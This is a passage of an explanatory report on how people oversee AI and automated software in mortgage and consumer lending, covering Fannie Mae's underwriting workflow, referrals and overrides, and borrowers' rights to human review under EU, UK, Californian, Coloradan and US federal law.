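# Human oversight of AI decisions in lending and mortgage processing, and how its failures are detected

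## How is an automated lending decision made, and where does a person come in?

Human oversight of AI in lending is the work people do to review, monitor and, where needed, change the credit decisions that software makes or recommends. Lenders use software to read applicants' documents, estimate home values, predict who will repay and, in many cases, approve or decline an application outright. Much of this predates the current wave of AI. Lenders have scored applicants statistically for decades. Since the 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy a large share of US mortgages from lenders, have each run an automated underwriting system. This software checks a loan application against credit rules and models and returns a recommendation, such as approve or refer.

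For US mortgages, software usually makes a recommendation and the lender decides, while for credit cards the software's output is often the decision. Much of the confusion about "AI lending decisions" comes from treating recommendations and decisions as the same thing.

### One mortgage, from submission to closing

Suppose a nurse applies for a loan to buy a house, and the lender plans to sell the loan to Fannie Mae. The nurse uploads pay stubs, tax forms and bank statements. Document-reading software sorts the pages by type, extracts figures such as monthly pay and account balances, and enters them in the loan file. A loan processor, the employee who assembles the file, handles pages the software could not read and requests anything missing. Lenders differ on whether the processor also checks the figures that the software extracted without trouble. If nobody does, every later step uses any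 number the software misread.

Software then orders the credit report and score. A person still has to check the report, because it can be wrong or incomplete. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-01, General Information on DU* (2021), a chapter of the rulebook for lenders that sell it loans, requires the lender to review the report and confirm that the underwriting system used accurate and complete credit data. If an applicant has no credit score, Freddie Mac's system can instead use the cash flow shown in a report on the applicant's bank accounts, according to the company's *Run with Opportunity*.

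The lender also needs a value for the house, which an automated valuation model estimates from past sales and property records. On many loans, an appraiser also inspects the property and writes a report, which the underwriter (the employee who judges the credit risk) reads and can question. On others, Fannie Mae accepts the submitted value without an appraisal. The order of these steps varies, and lenders often run the underwriting software first on an estimated value and again once the appraisal arrives.

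Fannie Mae's automated underwriting system, Desktop Underwriter (DU), weighs the borrower's equity, credit history, savings and income together, so a strength in one can offset a weakness in another. It can return four recommendations, none of which is a denial. "Approve/Eligible" means the credit risk is acceptable and the loan fits Fannie Mae's rules. "Approve/Ineligible" means the risk is acceptable but some other feature, such as the size of the loan, breaks a rule. "Refer with Caution" means the risk is too high for DU to approve, and "Out of Scope" means DU cannot assess that kind of loan.

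The recommendation arrives in a findings report, along with a list of what the lender still has to verify. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-11, DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022) explains that the report can also carry "potential red flag" messages. One appears when somebody has resubmitted the same file an unusual number of times, which can mean that an employee is adjusting the data until the recommendation improves. Red flags do not change the recommendation, so a file can receive an approval recommendation with a warning that a person has to act on.

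Many lenders add their own rules that are stricter than Fannie Mae's, such as a higher minimum credit score. Separate software usually applies these rules, which can stop an application that DU would have approved.

The file now reaches the underwriter. Fannie Mae requires the lender to use "prudent underwriting judgment", confirm that the data it submitted is accurate, and look for unfavorable or contradictory information that DU did not analyze. One example is a foreclosure in the credit report that DU failed to detect. The lender must then determine whether the loan still complies, whatever DU recommended. DU does not check whether the loan is legal under federal and state law, so that is entirely the lender's responsibility. Fannie Mae's guide gives these duties to "the lender" rather than to a named individual, but in practice an underwriter carries out most of them.

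If the nurse's file comes back as Refer with Caution, Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07, Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023) sets out the underwriter's next steps: check the data for errors, look for relevant facts outside the submission, correct the file and run it again, and consider whether extenuating circumstances caused any serious credit problems. If the credit report contains a material error, the underwriter should have the credit bureau correct it before resubmitting, according to Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*. If the recommendation does not change, and Fannie Mae buys manually underwritten loans of that type, the lender may underwrite the loan manually, which means a person assesses the risk under a separate set of rules.

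Manual underwriting is optional, so a lender that does none denies every loan that still has a Refer with Caution recommendation, even though the software did not deny it. The lender has some reason to do this, because Fannie Mae's limited waiver of certain promises that lenders make about the quality of their underwriting does not cover these loans. Freddie Mac's equivalent result is "Caution", and it tells lenders that a Caution "is not rejection". Freddie Mac's *Underwriting Reminders for Loan Product Advisor® Caution Risk Class Mortgages* (2023) is clearer than Fannie Mae's wording about who decides, referring to the "individuals responsible for making the final lending decision".

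An approval at this stage normally comes with conditions, such as a newer pay stub, proof of insurance, or an explanation of a large deposit. Software keeps the list and may match incoming documents to it, and the underwriter or processor marks each condition as met. Fannie Mae's *Accuracy of DU Data, DU Tolerances, and Errors in the Credit Report* (2019) requires the data in DU to describe the loan as it closed, so if the nurse takes out a car loan in the meantime, the lender has to update the file and run DU again. Then the lender gives final approval, the nurse signs, and the lender releases the money.

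A credit card or small personal loan can skip nearly all of this because there is no house to value, the sums are smaller, and the lender can price in some losses. The applicant types in an income and an address. Within seconds, software confirms the applicant's identity, pulls the credit report, computes a score, applies the lender's rules and sets a limit or an interest rate. People set up the process beforehand and can study the results afterwards, but no one reads the application unless it is referred to them.

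### What the software is

"AI" in a lending office can mean at least four kinds of program, and each requires different oversight. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a research prototype for credit decisions that keeps several of them separate, which makes it easier to see what each does.

A scoring model takes facts about an applicant and returns a number, usually the probability of default. Tiwari trained one on loans that Lending Club, a US online lender, issued between 2007 and 2016. It uses 18 facts, including income, loan amount and recent missed payments. Calibration then adjusts the model's raw output so that about 20% of loans with a predicted risk of 20% default. The predictions differed from the true default rates by an average of 29 percentage points before calibration and about 6 afterwards.

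Someone must choose a cutoff before a predicted probability of default can be used to make a lending decision. Tiwari's prototype classifies an applicant as a likely default when the probability is 0.23 or higher. If the model is well calibrated, about 77 of every 100 applicants exactly at that cutoff would repay. On loans from 2018, which the model had not seen, the classification was correct 65% of the time. Predicting that everyone would repay would have been correct 84% of the time, since only about 16% defaulted. The lower accuracy can be acceptable because a default usually costs a lender far more than a lost customer does. A sensible cutoff is therefore well below 50%, and it refuses many people who would have repaid. This means that refusing such an applicant is not, by itself, proof of an error. A reviewer looking for wrong decisions needs to check for something else, such as false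 data, a misapplied rule or unlawful treatment.

A rules engine applies conditions written by people, such as declining an application if monthly debts exceed a set share of income, or referring it for manual review if the address does not match the credit report. It does not learn from data. Its advantage for oversight is that anyone can read a rule and work out the result by hand. An error in a rule, such as a mistyped threshold, affects every applicant the rule applies to.

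A lender might use a language model, which produces text, to condense a 300-page loan file into one page for the underwriter or to draft the explanation of a denial. The summary can omit an important deposit or include a figure that appears nowhere in the file. An underwriter who reads only the summary has not reviewed the file itself, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes this more likely. Tiwari's prototype shows the reviewer passages from the lending policy separately from any generated text. The best search method for finding those passages ranked the right section first for 26 of 28 test questions.

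An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a series of steps. In lending, it could write to the borrower for a missing pay stub, order an appraisal, correct a field in the file and resubmit the application to DU. Tiwari limits the agent layer to passing each request to the right component, which it did correctly in 43 of 45 tests, and gives it no power to decide a loan. An underwriter can catch a bad summary before relying on it, but an agent may already have sent the letter to the borrower by the time anyone reads its log.

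### Who sees which files

With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output before anyone acts on it. With a human on the loop, a person monitors a system that acts by itself, and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match "in the loop" to high- and medium-risk uses and "on the loop" to low-risk ones. Lenders do not always follow that division, because they also consider speed and cost. A card decision that takes two seconds is too fast for a person to stop a particular denial, so a human on the loop has to watch the pattern of results and be able to change the cutoff or switch the system off.

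In a referral, the automated system sends an application to a human underwriter. An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. A high-side override denies an applicant the system would approve, and a low-side override approves one it would deny. The names refer to whether the applicant's score is above or below the passing mark.

Now take a personal lender that receives 1,000 applications. Its system approves 620 automatically, refers 230 to underwriters, and declines 150 automatically.

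| System's result | Applications | Who reads the file before the result takes effect | Override open to a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 620 | Nobody | High-side |
| Refer | 230 | An underwriter | Either, if the system attached a recommendation |
| Decline | 150 | Nobody | Low-side |

The underwriters see 230 of the 1,000 applications, or 23%. Suppose they approve 140 and decline 90. The lender has then turned down 240 people, and no employee has looked at 150 of those applications, which is more than 60%. The lender can still truthfully say that experienced staff review every case the system flags as difficult. A human is in the loop for 230 files, and on the loop for the other 770 only if someone is monitoring them.

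The system selects the cases for human review using its own measure of doubt, so some errors never reach a person. If document-reading software misreads an applicant's monthly pay of $5,200 as $520, the rules engine will calculate a debt-to-income ratio far over the limit. The file doesn't look borderline, so it joins the 150 automatic declines instead of the 230 cases sent to underwriters. Even excellent underwriters would miss this mistake because they never see the file. The lender's records would also show no low-side overrides among the automatic declines, which could be mistaken for evidence of accuracy even though nobody had reviewed those files.

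Mistakes among the 620 are more likely to be discovered, because a borrower who should not have received a loan may stop paying it. A wrong decline leaves no repayment record. Tiwari's data have the same gap, since all 1,345,310 records are loans that Lending Club issued and contain nothing on how rejected applicants would have fared. In the United States, a declined applicant receives an adverse action notice that gives the main reasons for the denial or explains how to get them. In the $520 case, the applicant may be the only person able to notice the error, and only if the reason is specific enough to point to income. To examine the 150, a lender has to deliberately send some of them to a person.

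At a lender that sells mortgages to Fannie Mae, the 620 approvals would be recommendations, and an underwriter would still have to check each one. DU does not issue declines, so the 150 declines would come from the lender's own rules, perhaps at a screening stage before an underwriter opens the file. People could therefore check every approval carefully while no one read the declines, as at the personal lender.

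### How far lenders have automated by 2026

Official surveys mostly count firms that use AI for any purpose, so they are a poor guide to who decides on loans. In October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth survey of the whole UK financial sector, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, reported the survey's headline figure of 86% and added that firms make only limited use of AI that trades by itself. Adoption was 75% in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and 58% two years before that.

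Across 118 firms in the 2024 round, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. These are shares of uses, so a fully automatic card-approval system counts the same as a chatbot for staff, however many decisions it makes. The survey also covered insurers, asset managers and others that make no loans. Of the firms surveyed, 46% reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, which affects how well their staff could oversee it.

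Fannie Mae surveyed senior executives at US mortgage lenders in 2023. National Mortgage News' *Mortgage lenders take one step forward, two back in AI use* reported that 7% had fully deployed AI or machine learning, while 22% were using it in a limited or trial way, up from 13% in the previous survey, which Ghavami (2023), a Fannie Mae vice president, dates to 2018. These figures are now out of date. They also seem low given how long lenders have used automated underwriting, probably because executives were thinking of newer tools of their own and did not count Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter (DU).

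In mid-2026 the mortgage industry still expected to need people. That June the Mortgage Bankers Association, the US industry's trade body, backed human-in-the-loop oversight in a white paper (Wolak, 2026, *MBA white paper urges unified AI framework for mortgage lenders*). The same month, Finkelstein (2026) noted in *Wither AI* that the federal law on licensing loan officers does not require an AI loan officer to have a license, but that other laws and the regulators still call for a responsible person.

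Unsecured consumer lending is much more automated. Upstart (2025), a US company that supplies models to more than 100 banks and credit unions, mainly for personal loans, reported that 91% of the 428,056 loans made through its platform in the third quarter of 2025 were fully automated. The share was the same a year earlier, when the platform made less than half as many loans. The figure covers only completed loans, and "fully automated" means only that no human involvement by Upstart was required from the first rate request to funding (or, for car loans, to the signed agreement).

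That percentage excludes applicants who never got a loan. Upstart also reported that 20.6% of rate inquiries ended in a loan, which implies about 2.1 million inquiries in the quarter, of which about 1.65 million did not end in a loan. Many of those people probably saw an offer and didn't take it. Upstart's results do not include the number of applicants its software turned down, or how many of those refusals a person read.

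## When does the law entitle a borrower to a human decision or review?

A refused applicant's right to human review depends mostly on where they live. Upstart's borrowers are in the United States, where federal law gives refused applicants a right to the reasons but no general right to a human reviewer. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, applicants refused by software alone can usually demand that a person review the decision. Colorado is due to introduce a similar right in January 2027.

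Some of these rights apply only if software made the decision alone, while others apply if software contributed to it, including the many loans where an underwriter signs off on a software recommendation. Nearly all of them take effect after a refusal, and only for applicants who ask.

### The EU restriction on purely automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision, so it is hard to argue that Article 22 doesn't cover lending.

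In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that a company can breach even if no applicant objects, although the wording suggests a right that an applicant has to claim. A lender therefore needs one of three exceptions before it lets software decide alone: the decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the applicant, EU or national law authorizes it and protects the applicant's interests, or the applicant has given explicit consent. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

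A lender in the EU that relies on the contract or on consent to make an automated decision must afterwards let the applicant obtain human intervention, put forward a point of view and contest the decision. If the lender relies on a national law instead, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that law, but the Court of Justice held that they must include the same three rights.

Most of the argument is about the contract exception. European data protection authorities have long held that a decision does not need to be automated if a less intrusive method would work as well. An online lender's promise of an answer in seconds is therefore a weak justification for automation, since an underwriter could read the same application in an hour. Volume is a better justification, because a lender with tens of thousands of applications a day could not staff a full review of each. Consent is an uncertain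 alternative to the contract exception, because an applicant who can get the loan only by agreeing has little choice.

If the personal lender with 1,000 applications operated in the EU, Article 22 would cover the 770 decisions that software made alone. The 620 people it approved would seldom have a reason to complain, but the 150 it declined would, including the applicant whose monthly pay the software misread as $520. The article would not cover the 90 people whom underwriters declined, provided that the underwriters did more than confirm the system's result.

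### When a credit score is itself the decision

Many lenders buy a score from a credit bureau instead of calculating their own. The bureau can then argue that it decides nothing, and the lender can argue that one of its employees decided. *OQ v Land Hessen* concerned this arrangement. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit bureau involved.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after the credit bureau SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner refused to order SCHUFA to do more, so OQ went to the administrative court in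 Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could count as an automated decision under Article 22.

The Court of Justice found that all three of the article's conditions were met. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score by automated means. The effect on the applicant was significant enough because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The judges concluded that a bureau makes an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on the score it produces.

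They also gave a practical reason. If only the lender's step counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from the bureau. The lender would have to explain the score instead, and lenders generally could not do so because they do not know how a bureau calculated it.

A bureau may therefore produce such scores only if one of the three exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court thought that only a German statute on scoring could provide an exception, and it seriously doubted that the statute was compatible with EU law. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

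The ruling does not outlaw credit scores, and it leaves vague when a lender draws strongly on one. The judges took "almost all cases" from the German court's findings and set no percentage. A bank that weighs the bureau's score alongside its own income checks, and approves a fair number of low scorers, has a good argument that it does not draw strongly on the score. To prove that, it would need records, starting with the share of low scorers it refuses.

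The remedy also suits this situation poorly, because human intervention has to come from the company that made the automated decision, which under this ruling is the bureau. An employee there can correct a mistaken entry and recalculate the score, but cannot grant the loan. The judgment offers little guidance on a lender that calculates a score and passes it to its own underwriter. One company then holds all the information, so the gap that worried the judges does not arise, and the outcome depends on whether the underwriter had a genuine role in the decision.

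### What the company has to explain

An applicant who can contest a decision still needs to know what to contest. In the leading case on this point, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had rated her creditworthiness as insufficient in an automated assessment.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the bureau, Dun & Bradstreet, to explain its method. The bureau objected that the method was a trade secret, but lost in court in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the bureau had done enough, even though it had supplied nothing further. The information it had supplied was also open to doubt, because the score it sent CK showed very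 good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

CK sued again, and an expert appointed by the Vienna court listed what the bureau should disclose. The list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the scores the bureau had calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation against them.

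In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation, in a form she can understand, of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not satisfy that duty, because neither is concise or easy to follow. The explanation must let her see which of her data the company used and how. The Court said that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

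For the applicant with the misread income, that might mean learning that the system would have reached a different result if the recorded pay had been $5,200 instead of $520. The applicant would see the mistake at once. Another part of the GDPR entitles applicants to see their data and check that it is correct. This gives a much better chance of finding the error than the lender's own records did, but the applicant still has to ask.

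Because the ruling uses the word "actually", a company cannot meet the duty with a general description of what its scores usually take into account. If the Vienna court finds that CK's real profile differed from the one she received, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference.

The Court of Justice ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal protected information, such as a trade secret, must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests in the individual case. The Court also held that an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake was incompatible with the GDPR.

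This kind of explanation suits a scorecard with a dozen factors. It is harder for a model with hundreds, because many changes could have reversed the result and the company chooses which one to mention. The company could truthfully tell an applicant that a higher income would have helped and leave out a disputed debt that mattered just as much. The judges held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining, but gave no rule for choosing among true explanations.

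The judgment also shares Article 22's limit to decisions that software makes alone. An applicant cannot rely on it if an underwriter rejected them after looking at a score from the lender's own model.

### The new right in consumer credit

The European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, whether or not a person also took part. It applies from 20 November 2026.

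Under Article 18, the European Union's *Obligation to assess the creditworthiness of the consumer* (2023), "human intervention" entitles the consumer to a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also express a point of view to the lender and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Lenders must tell consumers about the right to human intervention. When they reject an application they assessed automatically, they must also explain how to contest the decision.

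If the lender with 1,000 applications used software to score everyone, all 1,000 applicants could ask for human intervention under the directive, and the lender would have to tell the 240 people it declined how to request it. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the 90 whom underwriters declined would probably not have that right. The directive also solves the problem of the bureau employee who cannot grant a loan, because it places the duty on the lender.

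The right still has limits. The directive's preamble notes that a review need not end in a loan. Article 18 also forbids a lender to grant credit unless the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. A reviewer who sympathizes with an applicant therefore has to find something wrong or missing in the assessment before approving the loan. At least on paper, this makes it harder to justify overriding a rejection (a low-side override) than an approval (a high-side override). The drafting is also a little loose. The clause on reviews does not state that a person must carry them out, although it comes under the heading of human intervention, and the next paragraph of Article 18 refers to a "right to human assessment".

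The directive covers loans of up to €100,000, including very small ones, and extends to "buy now, pay later" schemes, in which a third party finances a purchase and the shopper repays over time. Lenders approve these loans in seconds at the checkout, so this may be where the right affects the most people.

The directive excludes credit secured by a mortgage and credit for acquiring or keeping property rights in land or a building. It does apply to a loan for renovating a home, even above €100,000, if the loan is not secured on property. A separate directive from 2014 governs mortgages. It requires lenders to tell rejected applicants if the decision was based on automated processing, but gives them no comparable right to human intervention. National parliaments may extend the new rules to mortgages. Where they have not, a home buyer must rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which seldom helps because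 an underwriter usually takes part in the decision.

The law is a directive, so it takes effect through national legislation, which was due by 20 November 2025. Monthio, which sells credit assessment software to lenders, reported that Denmark's version would take effect on 20 November 2026. By early December 2026, the right to a review had therefore been in force for about two weeks, too short a time to know how many applicants use it or how often a review changes the result. Most of the directive does not apply to credit agreements that already existed on the starting date.

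### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive give rights to applicants, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 mainly regulates the AI system and the people who oversee it. The Act places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the trade body for European leasing companies, confirms that these include AI intended to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit score. The category excludes fraud detection, and it also excludes lending to companies because it covers only natural persons.

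The preamble to the Consumer Credit Directive, which draws on the proposed AI Act, explains that such systems are classified this way because they determine people's access to money and to essential services such as housing, electricity and telecommunications. CK's phone contract is a small example of this.

Not all lending software counts as an AI system under the AI Act. The act's definition, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, depends on whether the system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A scoring model that learned from past loans fits that definition, but a rules engine that only applies conditions written by people probably does not. Article 22 of the GDPR still covers the rules engine.

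The act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer uses it. A bank that buys a scoring model is a deployer, while one that builds its own is normally both.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. The act requires separate confirmation by two people for some biometric identification systems, but has no such rule for credit. A lender could therefore comply with a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene.

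Article 26 requires the lender, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The lender must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Banks can meet some of the monitoring and record-keeping duties through the internal controls that financial law already requires.

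Article 86 gives applicants the right to have the deployer explain the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have seriously affected them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers decisions based on the system's output, even when an underwriter was involved. It does not entitle applicants to a second decision, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. The Consumer Credit Directive now provides one for consumer loans, so Article 86 matters most for mortgages.

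If a bureau runs the model and the lender receives only a number, as in the SCHUFA case, the lender may not be "using" the AI system in the act's sense. The applicant's right to an explanation from the deployer may then not apply to the company that refused the loan. Courts may well close this gap, as they did under the GDPR, but they have not yet had to.

### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties were supposed to start on 2 August 2026. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for credit scoring and other stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. According to the independent guide *Digital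 Omnibus on AI*, the official reason was that the technical standards and the bodies that check compliance were not ready.

The delay clearly covers Articles 14 and 26. It is less certain whether it covers Article 86, which is in a section on remedies in the act's chapter on monitoring and market surveillance, not in the chapter on high-risk systems. A lender can argue that the right to an explanation about a high-risk system doesn't begin until the high-risk rules apply, while a refused applicant can argue that it has existed since August 2026. A cautious lender would prepare now to answer requests for explanations, which should not be hard if it already has to explain its consumer credit decisions.

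According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, a system placed on the EU market before 2 December 2027 will have to meet the requirements only if somebody substantially modifies it after that date. The act's definition of a substantial modification, as Osborne Clarke reproduce it, refers to changes that the provider did not plan for in its first formal assessment of compliance. An older scoring model may never have had such an assessment, so it is unclear whether retraining it on newer loans would count. Lenders retrain models regularly, so if retraining does not count, much credit scoring could remain outside the act for years.

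The duty on staff knowledge of AI was not delayed. Article 4 has applied since February 2025 to every company that provides or uses AI. It originally required these companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since July 2026, they only have to take measures to support that understanding, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

### A proposal to loosen Article 22

The delay did not affect the GDPR. The title of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the three regulations it amends, and the GDPR is not among them. But *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, notes that the omnibus was only one part of a larger package that the European Commission published on 19 November 2025.

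Another bill in that package would rewrite Article 22 to list the circumstances in which companies may make purely automated decisions, replacing people's right not to be subject to them. The three exceptions would remain, but a company could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. Lenders would no longer face the argument that automation is unnecessary because an underwriter could have read the application in an hour, and automatic decisions on consumer loans would be much easier to defend legally. Applicants would keep the right to human intervention afterwards.

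This change appears to still be a proposal. Until the Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it, the existing wording and the two Court of Justice rulings on it apply.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has already made a similar change. It kept the GDPR, including Article 22, as domestic law when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026.

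Under the old article, a lender needed one of the three exceptions before software could decide alone. The new articles generally allow a lender to automate a significant decision if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data, though strict limits remain for sensitive data. The lender must tell the applicant about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rights apply to mortgages and other loans.

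A solely automated decision triggers the entitlement. The new articles define such a decision as one in which no person was meaningfully involved, and anyone judging that involvement must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account, but it does not bind them because it came after the UK left the EU. They could also reach a similar result through the reference to profiling, because a reviewer who always follows a credit bureau's score may well not count as meaningfully involved.

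For the lender with 1,000 applications, the outcome in the UK is close to that under Article 22. The 150 people the software declined can ask for human intervention, but the 90 the underwriters declined can do so only if the underwriters' involvement was not meaningful. The UK has no counterpart to the EU's broader right for consumer credit.

### California and Colorado

California's rules on automated decision-making technology appear highly relevant to lenders. The state's privacy agency wrote them under the California Consumer Privacy Act, and businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions on significant matters, which expressly include loans. The business must notify people beforehand. It must also let them opt out, unless it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to change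 the decision.

The rules will not apply to most consumer lending, because the California Consumer Privacy Act exempts personal information that the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act already covers. The federal act covers information that financial companies collect about people seeking products for personal or household use, which includes nearly everything in an ordinary loan application. Another exemption covers much credit bureau data. The rules will mostly apply to less common cases, such as an individual borrowing for a business. If software rejects a Californian's credit card application, the applicant will usually have no right under these rules to appeal to a human.

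In 2024 Colorado passed what many called the first comprehensive AI law in the United States, but on 14 May 2026, before that law took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one. The new law gives consumers a right to request "meaningful human review and reconsideration" after an adverse decision, according to *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the Colorado General Assembly's official summary. The business must describe the technology's role in plain language within 30 days of the decision. Consumers can also see the personal data the technology used and have factual errors corrected.

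Colorado's trigger is much broader than California's. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the technology only has to "materially influence" the decision, meaning that its output was more than a trivial factor. An underwriter who refuses a mortgage partly because of an automated recommendation would probably meet that test. If the lender with 1,000 applications operated in Colorado, the right would extend to the 150 automatic declines and probably to the 90 declines by underwriters. The law also covers some differences in price and other terms, so an approval on very poor terms could qualify.

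But according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, a business must provide human review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable, a phrase that lenders and the state's attorney general are likely to interpret differently. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a business normally gets 60 days to fix a violation first.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft or route information for human review. This exclusion would seem to cover a language model that condenses a loan file for an underwriter, even if its summary omitted a deposit that would have led to approval.

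It is not entirely settled which lenders the law covers. Goodwin read it as removing the exemptions that the 2024 law gave to banks and credit unions. BillTrack50 (2026), a service that follows state legislation, described the version before the Senate in early May as exempting certain entities that already comply with other legal obligations. Both could be right if the remaining exemptions are narrow, but a bank should check the final text to see whether it is covered. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

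### US federal law

None of this applies to most Americans, who depend on federal law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to send an adverse action notice, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute mistakes in their credit reports. Neither act entitles a refused applicant to have a person at the lender reconsider the application. A lender may choose to offer reconsideration, and many card issuers do so by telephone.

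A right to reasons can still lead to a correction if an applicant, such as the one whose pay was misread, calls the lender to point out the error. Unlike under EU or UK law, the lender has no general legal duty to assign a person to the case.

### The duties compared

The table uses "after" for a review or explanation that an applicant can normally obtain only once the decision exists.

| Rule | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Before or after the decision | Applies from |
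|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (EU) | The lender, or a credit bureau if the lender draws strongly on its score | A significant decision that software makes alone | A person must take part before, unless an exception applies; then review after, on request | 25 May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 (EU, not mortgages) | The lender | Any automated processing of personal data in the creditworthiness assessment | After, on request | 20 November 2026 |
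| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | The provider of the system | A system for scoring individuals' credit | Design duty before use; no review of each decision | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26 (EU) | The lender, as deployer | Use of such a system | Oversight during use; no review of each decision | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The lender, as deployer | A harmful decision based on the system's output | Explanation after, on request; no review | 2 December 2027, or arguably 2 August 2026 |
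| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | The lender | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | After, on request | 5 February 2026 |
| California rules on automated decisions | The business, but most consumer loan data is exempt | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision | Opt-out before, or human appeal after | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | The lender, as deployer | An adverse decision that technology materially influenced | After, on request, where commercially reasonable | 1 January 2027, unless a court challenge delays it |
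| US federal credit law | The lender | A denial or other adverse action | Reasons after; no general right to human review | Already in force |

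## What do US regulators and mortgage buyers expect?

Neither US federal law nor the AI rules of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the companies that buy mortgages, require a person to review every loan. Lenders must explain their refusals and test the software they use to value homes. Those that sell loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac must also keep written policies on AI and make someone responsible for those policies. Bank supervisors publish guidance too, but their 2026 guidance is explicitly unenforceable. A mortgage lender's firmest duties on AI in general therefore come from its contracts with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

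### The duty to give specific reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, age and marital status, and gives applicants who are refused credit the right to know why. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses and its adverse action notice does not include the reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask for them, and the lender then has 30 days to answer.

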